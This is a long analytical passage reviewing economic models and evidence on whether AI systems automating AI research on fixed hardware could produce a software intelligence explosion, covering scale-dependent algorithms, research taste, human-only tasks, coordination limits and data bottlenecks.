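A critic in the online discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* disputed the last claim. The original papers on the transformer and two other major advances used training runs of only about 10^19 calculations, which is roughly an hour's work for one modern chip and about one ten-millionth of the compute used in the frontier runs of 2025. Researchers can discover an advance at small scale even if it is much more valuable at large scale, provided they can predict how its benefits grow. The critic also noted that the team tested only one technique from the compute-dependent group, multi-query attention. The team measured its effect on training, although its purpose is to make finished models more efficient to run.

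This is a good answer to the claim about discovery, though the critic conceded that modern algorithms may be less predictable than these famous examples. Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and described many innovations that looked good at small scale but not at large scale. The answer also doesn't show how much an algorithm helps a laboratory that can't scale up.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, at several sizes. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy performance target and 29 times as much at a harder one.

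The gap widens because the transformer's errors fall faster as compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the avoidable part of an LSTM's error is proportional to compute to the power −0.06, and a transformer's to compute to the power −0.09. If the two perform equally well at some small scale, a transformer with 100 times that compute matches an LSTM with 1,000 times as much as at the small scale. The transformer is then ten times as efficient, even though neither algorithm has changed.

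Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, that efficiency has increased 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for about 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in efficiency, or 88%. For runs of 10^16 calculations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

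These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 runs used about a million times as much compute as a run of 10^16 calculations. Gundlach and colleagues also note that better tuning might have narrowed the gap between LSTMs and transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of existing models, put the transformer's gain at only 7.2 times, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

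### What scale-dependence implies for fixed hardware

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the same research to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved at constant compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. For runs held at 10^18 calculations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, which a laboratory can make only once.

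The difference may be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, are twice as efficient at every scale. Forethought cites two later estimates in which the gain grows with scale, reaching 7 times at 10^22 calculations in one and 20 times at 10^20 in the other.

If software improves only half as fast as it has historically when compute is held constant, estimates of λ/β based on the historical rate are about twice as high as they should be, because that rate includes gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research. Chan and colleagues list this as a reason the true returns to research could be lower than published estimates. Cunningham and colleagues likewise treat training compute as a possible bottleneck separate from experimental compute.

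Scale-dependence also weakens the plan to keep the frontier fixed. As the laboratory learns to train the same model with less compute, its training runs shrink, and algorithms that work best at large scale become less useful. In the invented example, an algorithm that gives a tenfold gain at one size gives no gain in runs a thousand times smaller. The laboratory would have to rely on improvements that work at any scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that those they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold.

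However, much recent progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and an early example kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation can't by itself produce a model better than any existing one, but AI researchers might also build better training tasks and generate better data on fixed hardware. Epoch AI thinks scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

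Forethought adds that evidence from past algorithms may be a poor guide to larger scales. Each increase in compute may make new kinds of improvement possible, and some could be more productive than the transformer. More improvements might therefore be available to an explosion that began after further hardware growth than to one that began today, even if hardware then stayed fixed.

### Progress as near-frontier experiments became rarer

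Davidson's historical argument against the near-frontier model holds only if algorithmic progress did not slow as these experiments became rarer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* supports this, finding no clear decline in the rate of progress after the transformer appeared in 2017.

Josephson replies that the meaning of a "small" experiment has changed. A run on a few hundred modern chips is small compared with the training of GPT-4 but far larger than most experiments of a few years earlier. It may be large enough to show which ideas depend on scale, even if it uses a tiny share of the frontier run's compute. This explains the steady progress, but Josephson thereby concedes much of Davidson's point. If an experiment's absolute size matters, better software can reduce the compute each one needs, so the same hardware can run more of them.

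The other reply is that a growing number of researchers made up for the loss. This conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ near zero, because at that value more researchers can't replace missing experiments. The reply requires a higher σ, which would also mean a higher ceiling on what AI researchers could achieve with fixed hardware.

Scale-dependence is a better explanation for the sceptic to use. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and larger budgets raise measured efficiency even without new discoveries. They calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Discoveries could therefore have become rarer as near-frontier experiments did, while the measured rate of progress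 stayed the same. If so, the historical record is weak evidence that a laboratory with fixed chips could keep progressing, because its training runs would stop growing too.

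## Research taste as the factor that keeps growing

Even if a laboratory can't run more experiments, it may still learn more from each one. The AI Futures Project expects that if a software intelligence explosion happens, better research taste will be its main cause. In the project's model, experiment throughput eventually stops rising if compute is fixed, but taste multiplies throughput, so better taste can keep research effort growing.

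### How the model works

A reader who had talked to two of the modellers set out the model's equations in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced it. The first step adds up human and AI coding labour over many coding tasks. The modellers then take roughly the square root of the total, because a hundred coders working in parallel don't finish a project a hundred times sooner than one.

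The second step combines this labour with experiment compute in a CES function to give throughput. Compute enters the function raised to the power 0.65. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, and because ρ is negative, throughput has a ceiling when compute is fixed. The modellers are very unsure how high that ceiling is. Their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the normal speed.

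If both inputs equal 1 today and ρ is −0.155, a ceiling of 2 implies a weight on compute (α) of about 0.90, and a ceiling of 201 implies about 0.44. Throughput approaches the ceiling slowly. If the ceiling is 20, near the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold increase in coding labour roughly doubles throughput, and a millionfold increase raises it about sixfold.

In the model's third step, taste, the median human researcher scores 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile scores 3.7. The taste of AI systems rises as a power of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the software level. AI systems replace every researcher whose taste is worse than theirs, and the laboratory's taste is the average of those who remain. The laboratory's taste therefore rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the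 AI's judgment.

Research effort is T × X and enters the Jones equation with λ = 1. The resulting software makes AI systems better at coding and at choosing experiments.

### Acceleration through taste alone

Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed and throughput has reached its ceiling. Let m be the number of times taste doubles (usually a fraction) each time effective compute doubles. With training compute fixed, effective compute is proportional to S, so taste rises as S^m. Since throughput is constant, research effort also rises as S^m, so the feedback exponent n equals m. The growth rate of software is therefore proportional to S^(m−β), and growth accelerates if m is greater than β. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

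The project expresses the result as the time each doubling takes compared with the one before. Taste doubles whenever software improves by a factor of 2^(1/m), so the ratio of successive doubling times is

2^(β/m − 1)

A ratio below 1 means acceleration. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the median case as 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), which fits this formula if β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each doubling then takes about 20% longer than the last, so the median case has no taste-only singularity. But the parameters are uncertain, and 38% of simulations using estimates from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, meet the condition for one. In 17%, the doublings shorten at least as fast as in the project's earlier model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

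These percentages measure the forecasters' uncertainty, not how often anyone has observed such a process. According to the project, only some of its parameters are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the estimates of taste but listed no new value for ρ. The table shows each forecaster's median for the "slope", which measures how fast AI taste improves, and for the gap between top and median researchers. The last two columns are calculations that scale Lifland's earlier m by the slope and the logarithm of the gap, and keep β at 0.315.

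| Forecaster | Slope | Gap | Implied m | Each doubling of taste compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | About 20% longer |
| Lifland, after the update | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | About 7% longer |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | About 8% shorter |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | About 11% shorter |

Modest differences in judgment therefore determine whether the median case accelerates. With Lifland's new values, more than 38% of simulations probably meet the condition, though the update gives no new figure. But the model now also includes the time a laboratory needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast progress less likely.

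### Why other simulations still reach superintelligence

Many simulations reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's original parameters, the median simulation takes about five years to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence, and 43% take less than three.

One reason is that growth slows very gradually when m is just below β. The project defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median one. If the best human is at the 99.9th percentile, this AI's taste is 3.7³ (about 51) times the median. At m = 0.248, effective compute has to double about 15 times to raise taste from the best human's level to this AI's.

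Improving taste can greatly speed up software progress even where it doesn't cause an explosion. With fixed compute, software must supply all 15 doublings, but its growth rate only halves over that span. If software starts by doubling every six months, the 15 doublings take about 11 years. They would take about 61 years if taste stopped improving at the start. If taste keeps improving and automation has already made progress ten times faster, they take about one year.

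The other reason is that compute also grows in the model. If training compute quadruples every year, it supplies two of the 15 doublings each year. If experiment compute also quadruples, the ceiling on throughput rises about 2.5-fold a year. Better coding helps a little too, until throughput levels off. In some simulations the explosion fizzles, and the AI project needs more compute to reach superintelligence. The share of simulations that reach superintelligence within a few years is therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory could do without new hardware.

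### The evidence on human taste

In the model, taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Taste at 3.1 standard deviations above the median is 3.7 times the median, which makes that factor about 1.5.

In the discussion, one of the modellers cited a survey of 12 people to support this assumption. If it holds, a standard deviation should be worth as much near the top of the human range as lower down. In the median answer, the ratio of the two values was 1.01 if respondents were picturing 1,000 researchers, or 0.95 if they were picturing 100. The modeller advised readers to treat these results with great caution. The survey collected opinions about what good researchers contribute and did not measure their contributions.

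The size of the gap is just as uncertain. The survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites suggests a gap of about six rather than 3.7. The reader who summarised the model suspected that averaging understates the contribution of the best people, because they can set the direction for everyone else.

The forecasters estimated the slope even more indirectly. For the original model, they looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures, and assumed that taste would improve at a similar pace.

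### Measuring the taste of AI systems

Some direct evidence about AI taste predates 2026. A commenter under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cited several earlier studies, and thought they put models from about a year before at least roughly level with a PhD student from a top institution in machine-learning research. In 2026, *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave the two clearly different scores.

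Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. No other model did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it spent little effort on reasoning. Models often chose differently when the proposals appeared in the opposite order, and gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it.

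A low score is hard to interpret because the human standard is noisy. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose only to 68%, even among confident judgments. The 77% figure covers only confident judgments that also had a large difference in scores. Anthropic explains that human judgment is the only available standard for questions this hard to verify.

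The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers, although the same model did no better than chance in the test by Baig and colleagues. Both results could be right if taste depends on the kind of research. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter writing on behalf of the team distinguishes taste in research with easily verified results from taste in research with results that are hard to verify, and expects developers to train on the first kind. Much of the work of making software more efficient has easily verified results, so the P-Zero result may be more relevant to an explosion. It influenced Lifland's and Halstead's new estimates, although outsiders can't yet check it.

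*TastyBench* tests whether models can predict which approaches will prove useful, measuring usefulness by how quickly a paper gathers citations. This measure needs no expert judges, but papers on fashionable subjects also gather citations quickly.

None of these tests measures T as the model defines it. If the better of two proposals yields 2 units of progress and the worse yields 1, choosing at random yields 1.5 on average, and choosing correctly 77% of the time yields 1.77, a gain of only 18%. If the better proposal yielded 100 units, the same accuracy would raise the average by about 53%. Researchers would need to know how much proposals vary in value to convert test scores into taste. They would then have to track taste across models with known effective compute to estimate m.

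### Whether taste could replace experiments

Kokotajlo makes a more ambitious case for taste in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*. He observes that the very best researchers seem perhaps ten times better than those at the 90th percentile, depending on the field, even though their brains are about the same size and their genes and experience are similar. If such small differences have such large effects, and the distribution shows no sign of a limit, human brains are probably far from the best possible.

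He concludes that a vastly larger human population would contain researchers at least ten times better than today's best. Minds that differed more from ours, such as ones with a thousand times the size or experience, should be better still. He argues that a researcher with enough taste could infer the next design from experiments others had already run, without needing new ones. If each doubling of taste also took less time than the last, the result would be what he calls a "Tastularity". Even without that acceleration, gains in taste would add to gains in speed and in the number of AI researchers, and together these might be enough for an explosion.

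The model's numbers support a weaker version of the first step. With a gap of 4 at the 99.9th percentile, a researcher at that level is only about 2.3 times as good as one at the 90th. A population a trillion times larger would produce a best researcher perhaps four to seven times better than today's. An improvement of ten times or more, as in Kokotajlo's version, would require a distribution with more extreme outliers. Differences in results may also overstate differences in taste, since successful researchers tend to get more compute and better colleagues.

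Greenblatt agreed that taste could raise the returns to better algorithms. He suggested that AI research labour might rise as the 1.3 power of algorithmic improvement instead of in direct proportion to it, though he had no strong view on the size of the effect. He also described how a laboratory could train taste by having AI systems predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, which is more than any human could practise on. The laboratory could then skip the experiments whose results the AI could predict with confidence and use its compute for the most informative ones.

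### Taste as a stock that goes stale

Greenblatt's method needs experiments to learn from, and *You Can't Skip Exploration* argues that the same is true of taste in general. It defines taste as a learned feel for which observations will be informative. Some principles of good research carry over between fields, but most taste is specific to one field, and people acquire it by doing research there. Taste is therefore a kind of capital that a laboratory builds up through experiments. It also depreciates, because intuitions formed on older methods become less reliable as the field changes, and AI changes quickly.

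In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, taste depends on effective compute rather than on how many experiments the laboratory has run. The difference matters when compute is fixed. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a month and each adds the same amount to its taste, so that taste rises by a constant amount each month. With λ = 1, software eventually grows in proportion to t^(2/β), compared with t^(1/β) if taste had stopped improving. Growth is much faster, but its rate still falls, so there is no explosion.

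Depreciation may put a ceiling on taste, depending on what makes taste go stale. If 5% of the laboratory's taste goes stale every month and its experiments add 1,000 units, taste stops rising at 20,000 units, just as the stock of machines stopped at 400 in the earlier example. This could happen if rival laboratories kept changing the field. But if the laboratory's own discoveries make its taste outdated, taste goes stale more slowly as progress slows. If each doubling of software makes a fixed share of taste obsolete, taste still rises without limit in this example, though more slowly than without depreciation.

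Taste could cause an explosion here only if AI systems also learned more taste from each experiment as software improved. If the amount learned per experiment rises as S^k, growth accelerates only if k is greater than β. This condition has the same form as the project's, but it concerns how efficiently AI systems learn from experience, which none of the tests above measures.

AI systems have advantages as learners. *You Can't Skip Exploration* points out that copies of an AI could share everything they observe, see far more experiments than any human could in a lifetime, and discuss each result at length. They could also study laboratory records and interviews with experts. But these records and interviews would mainly give a one-time boost, because records of past research become less useful as the field changes and much of what experts know is never written down.

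### Limits on taste

The essay also argues that even the fastest and best-informed reasoner would have to run experiments to discover anything new. Suppose one of 1,024 designs is the best, all are equally likely, and each experiment answers one yes-or-no question. Testing the designs one at a time could take 1,023 experiments. A perfect researcher could halve the possibilities with each experiment and finish in 10. No researcher could guarantee an answer in fewer, so in this example taste could improve progress per experiment at most about a hundredfold.

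Kokotajlo could reply that past experiments already contain much of the information. If they rule out all but four of the designs, two new experiments are enough. But where existing results are equally consistent with several designs, reasoning alone cannot settle which is best. A perfect simulation could, but it would save no compute, because simulating an AI training run exactly means performing the same calculations. A laboratory would need an approximation that used less compute, and would have to test its accuracy.

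If research taste has a maximum, software progress with fixed compute eventually slows. Once taste reaches that maximum and throughput has levelled off, research effort is constant, and β determines how quickly progress slows. If the maximum is far above human taste, however, an explosion could run for a long time first.

The AI Futures Model includes such a maximum. One of the modellers said in the discussion that taste grows more slowly than the simple exponential formula implies, and that the formula is a good approximation only around the human range. The project left these limits out when it calculated the 38%, and says they slow progress somewhat but usually make little difference before superintelligence.

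Nobody can check that judgment against data, because the superintelligent researcher in the model is about nine standard deviations above the median human and the survey of 12 people covers only about the first three. The reader who summarised the model had no idea whether someone that far above the median would have ideas about 50 times better. If each further standard deviation added less than the last, m would shrink as AI improved, and growth could slow well before taste reached its maximum.

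### Whether taste and throughput multiply

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than the values of the parameters. One such dispute is whether taste and throughput are independent enough to multiply. If a laboratory learns taste from its experiments, taste will improve more slowly when throughput stops growing, and a model that treats the two as independent will overestimate progress with fixed compute. Better researchers may also find ways to run each experiment with less compute. A modeller could count that as higher throughput or as better taste, but counting it as both would overstate research effort.

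Coding may also be hard to separate from taste. The reader suggested that they could be two ends of one range of skills, from small decisions to large ones. If so, an AI that could do all of a laboratory's coding would probably already have good taste.

Taste can substitute for throughput. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work. If it can test only 10, random selection finds 0.1 successes on average, while perfect selection finds all 10, a hundredfold gain. If it can test all 1,000, it finds the same 10 whatever its taste. Good selection is therefore most valuable when experiments are scarce, which favours Kokotajlo's view of a laboratory with fixed chips. But once every experiment succeeds, better selection adds nothing, and taste can raise output only by producing better ideas or drawing more from each result.

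The formula R = T × X also conflicts with the most extreme version of Kokotajlo's argument, which supposes that enough taste would make new experiments unnecessary. Under the formula, research effort is zero when X = 0, however good the researchers are. The model would need another term to represent progress made by reasoning from existing results alone, and that term could keep growing even if a laboratory used none of its compute for experiments.

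## Other factors that can stop: human-only tasks, coordination and data

Better taste and more experiments won't speed up research for long if another necessary factor stops improving. People may still have to do some tasks that AI systems can't. A laboratory may be unable to coordinate all its AI researchers, or may run out of data for them to learn from.

### Tasks that only people can do

The Jones equation measures all research labour on one scale, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

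Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI systems can do some, on which AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the model combines them using a CES function with σ below 1 (ρ below 0). As a result, the tasks that receive the least work limit how much the others contribute.

In this model, AI progress can help by increasing capability or efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. An AI system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli treats doing a task very well as equivalent to doing it adequately with less compute.

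Suppose a laboratory has L human researchers and AI labour equal to X more, and AI can do a share a of the tasks. Research effort can't exceed the total labour, L + X. However large X becomes, it also can't exceed

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

The table shows the result for 1,000 people and σ = 0.5. It measures research effort by the number of people needed to achieve the same without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 9,000 | AI labour of 90,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
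|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 3,960 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 52,600 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 10 million |

If AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises research effort by just 10%, because people still have to do the other half. Extending AI from 90% to 99% of the tasks doesn't raise research effort if AI labour stays at 9,000, because the same labour is spread over more work. So if either capability or efficiency stops improving, that limits how far research effort can grow.

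The cap can still be far above the present level. If research needed its tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), automating 90% of them would let people do ten times as much of the remaining work, so maximum output would be ten times what people could achieve alone. At σ = 0.5, the maximum would be a hundred times as high as what they could achieve alone, because the laboratory could partly make up for scarce human work by doing more of the automated tasks.

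### The evidence that tasks hold one another back

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Charles Jones of the Jones equation), uses a similar model for research in general. In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget to spend on people or machines, including AI. In the paper's main example, ρ is −1 and machines initially take a third of the budget.

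If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would initially go only 2.25 times faster. If AI did half of those tasks, and microscopes, telescopes and other equipment did the rest, infinitely productive AI would make research 1.44 times faster. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, the maximum speedup would rise to 4 times, and if it took over 90% of them, to 225 times.

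A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, no matter how good it is at them. AI must also be about 100 times as productive as today's machines if it automates 60% of the tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it automates 80%.

Jones supports his choice of ρ with earlier estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which ρ was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median one. However, these estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, not from changes in machines. He also points out that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

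This is good evidence that speeding up one task rarely transforms a field, but weaker evidence about AI research, where the same systems could take over most tasks at once. Jones himself expects much larger gains in fields where nearly all the work is cognitive, such as software design, than in fields where experiments make up much of the work, such as drug development. AI research involves a great deal of both cognitive work and experiments.

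### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

The human-only tasks need not disappear for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli assumes that their share shrinks as S^(−μ) when software improves, and that AI labour on fixed chips grows as S^η. The maximum set by the human-only tasks then rises as S^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run research effort follows whichever grows more slowly, so the feedback exponent n is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). An explosion requires both

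λη > β and λμ/(1−σ) > β

Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and η = 1, so that AI labour grows fast enough for an explosion. If μ is 0.2, the human-only tasks limit research effort to rising as S^0.4, and growth eventually slows. Raising η to 10 wouldn't prevent the slowdown. But if μ is 0.3, effort can rise as S^0.6 and progress accelerates, even though a tenfold improvement in software only halves the share of work that needs people.

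Fast capability progress can't make up for slow efficiency progress either. Tadepalli compares efficiency progress to population growth because it increases the number of automated researchers. Without it, a fixed number of AI researchers is spread over more and more tasks.

The human-only share can shrink indefinitely only if every task can eventually be automated. If people always had to make decisions that account for 1% of a laboratory's work, research effort would have a ceiling. That ceiling would be only 100 times what the people could achieve alone at σ = 0, but 10,000 times at σ = 0.5, where an explosion might run for a long time before reaching it.

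### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli tests the two conditions by comparing the rates of improvement in efficiency and capability with the growth rate of research labour. Each comparison gives a ratio that must exceed 1 for an explosion.

He estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The continuously compounded growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio for efficiency is 1.07.

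Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more compute.

He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Software progress alone would then cut the human-only share by about 69% a year. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling set by human-only tasks would rise about 20-fold a year, which gives a capability ratio of 3.45.

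Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the five other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

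The estimates of efficiency disagree widely. Tadepalli's average gives half its weight to the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, which alone would give a ratio of about 1.4. The other half goes to three estimates based on training. One of these counts only gains that don't depend on the scale of training, and would give a ratio of about 0.1. It may be the most relevant estimate for a laboratory with fixed chips, but it measures the compute needed to train AI researchers, not to run them.

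The capability ratio is large but uncertain. The estimate of how common long tasks are is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none with a measured time above 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour would reduce the ratio to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, so an AI system could complete very long ones and still need people to decide what to investigate.

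### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers. It leaves out compute for training and experiments, though he calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The 49% therefore applies to a laboratory that always has enough compute for experiments. He allows for experiment compute indirectly by using a higher growth rate of research inputs as the top of his range, which would give an efficiency ratio of 0.8.

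The model also has no separate role for research taste beyond the human level. An AI system with superhuman taste would count only as more efficient at choosing experiments, so it couldn't compensate for slow work on other tasks. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, taste multiplies everything else.

Tadepalli says a different model would be needed if AI could do every research task. Judging by his formula, only the efficiency condition would then remain, and it held in 56% of his simulations. Full automation would therefore remove the limit set by human tasks but would not make an explosion much more likely.

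### Coordinating many AI researchers

A laboratory with no human-only tasks left could still have more AI researchers than it can use. Standard models allow for some wasted effort by setting λ below 1, but in these models enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, who gave the robot factory example, argues that a laboratory can divide up, carry out in parallel and recombine only a limited amount of work at any moment. He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology".

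In his model, effective research input is the smaller of two quantities:

R = min(N, P)

N is the raw research input, such as the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, and P is the amount that the laboratory can use productively at once. If P stops improving, it caps research effort. Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough in the past for the supply of researchers to matter more. Automation could change this by making N grow much faster.

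One reason for the limit is that experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth. Many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra compute allows more runs at the same time but doesn't shorten any of them. He gives faster chips as an example of a remedy, but a laboratory with fixed hardware can't buy them and would have to find training methods that need fewer sequential steps.

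A laboratory also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possibility at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter is a single bit. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

The other reason is that researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI systems doing research have some advantages here, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

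He gives no estimate of the limit or of how long it would delay an explosion, and says that the key parameter has barely been studied. The outcome can depend heavily on it, as an invented example shows. Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5, N rises in proportion to S, and software initially grows at 100% a year, compounded continuously. If P keeps up with N, the model diverges after two years. If P starts level with N but rises only as S^0.75, the model diverges after four years. If P rises as S^0.5, growth stays at 100% a year, and if P rises more slowly than that, the growth rate falls.

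A high cap might do little to prevent rapid progress. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time gain in coordination. Suppose that in the same example P starts at 100 times N and never improves. Software still becomes 100 times as good in 1.8 years, and is by then growing ten times as fast as at the start. Growth begins to slow only after that, and its rate doesn't fall back to the original level until software is 10,000 times as good.

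Coordination also limits only the number of researchers a laboratory can use. Trammell notes that each AI system could become more intelligent or develop better research taste. If P is fixed but each researcher achieves more, research effort can keep rising. If coordination stops improving, this caps the gains from adding researchers but only limits how efficiently they can be improved.

We can't tell from the historical record how P will behave, because laboratories have never had so many researchers at once. If algorithms had improved more slowly than research inputs grew, the model would rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but faster improvement no longer shows that an explosion would happen. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Researchers could then see how many agents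 can work on a problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

### The case that data could stop growing

AI systems also need data to learn from. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a data centre full of AI researchers couldn't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything, because becoming good at most tasks requires practice on real problems. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so an isolated AI could keep raising its test scores without becoming more useful.

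Reed's main evidence is that progress seems to come one skill at a time. The company Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week building a training environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks coding has advanced fastest because the internet contains code itself, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. He also reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test.

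Reed argues that the supply of data is zero for most tasks, so it wouldn't help if AI learned more from each example. This responds to the usual argument that such learning would make a fixed supply of data only a limit on efficiency.

Reed doesn't think simulations can supply the missing data either. An AI may be unable to judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand, and some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people act. On this view, the use of AI throughout the economy determines how fast it can acquire new skills. Reed admits that his claim about what data AI companies hold is partly a guess.

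Most of this argument concerns skills such as running a company, which a software intelligence explosion doesn't need at first. But Reed extends it to AI research in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. He says much of what researchers know is in individuals' heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of a chip manufacturer recorded their work, collecting the data and learning to use it would take many rounds. He expects such delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

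Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs, which supplies training environments, told Transformer that his company depends on scarce human experts and that building environments too quickly would produce "slop".

### Why Davidson expects only a delay

Davidson replies in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that an AI company has full access to the work that matters most for an explosion, its own AI research. The company can watch where its systems fail and build training tasks to fix those failures, so the supply of real problems isn't zero, at least for this work.

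He also argues that an explosion doesn't need a growing amount of data. Better software means reaching the same capability with less compute and data, and a laboratory can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Davidson takes data quality more seriously, since much recent progress may depend on it. So far, companies have obtained good data largely from human experts and human-written software. Once AI surpasses the best people, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. He thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, and because an AI can produce better examples by thinking for longer. But thinking for longer uses more compute, and the supply of compute is fixed.

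He calls another problem the "paradigm tax". Today's AI systems learned current methods from millions of articles, discussions and pieces of code. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists, and a few papers by the inventor wouldn't replace it. AI could therefore match human researchers on today's methods but fall behind them on its own inventions, until it creates enough training material or learns to need less.

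Davidson concludes that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Like a one-time change in the number of chips, this would leave λn − β unchanged, so data would limit efficiency. He would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of an explosion.

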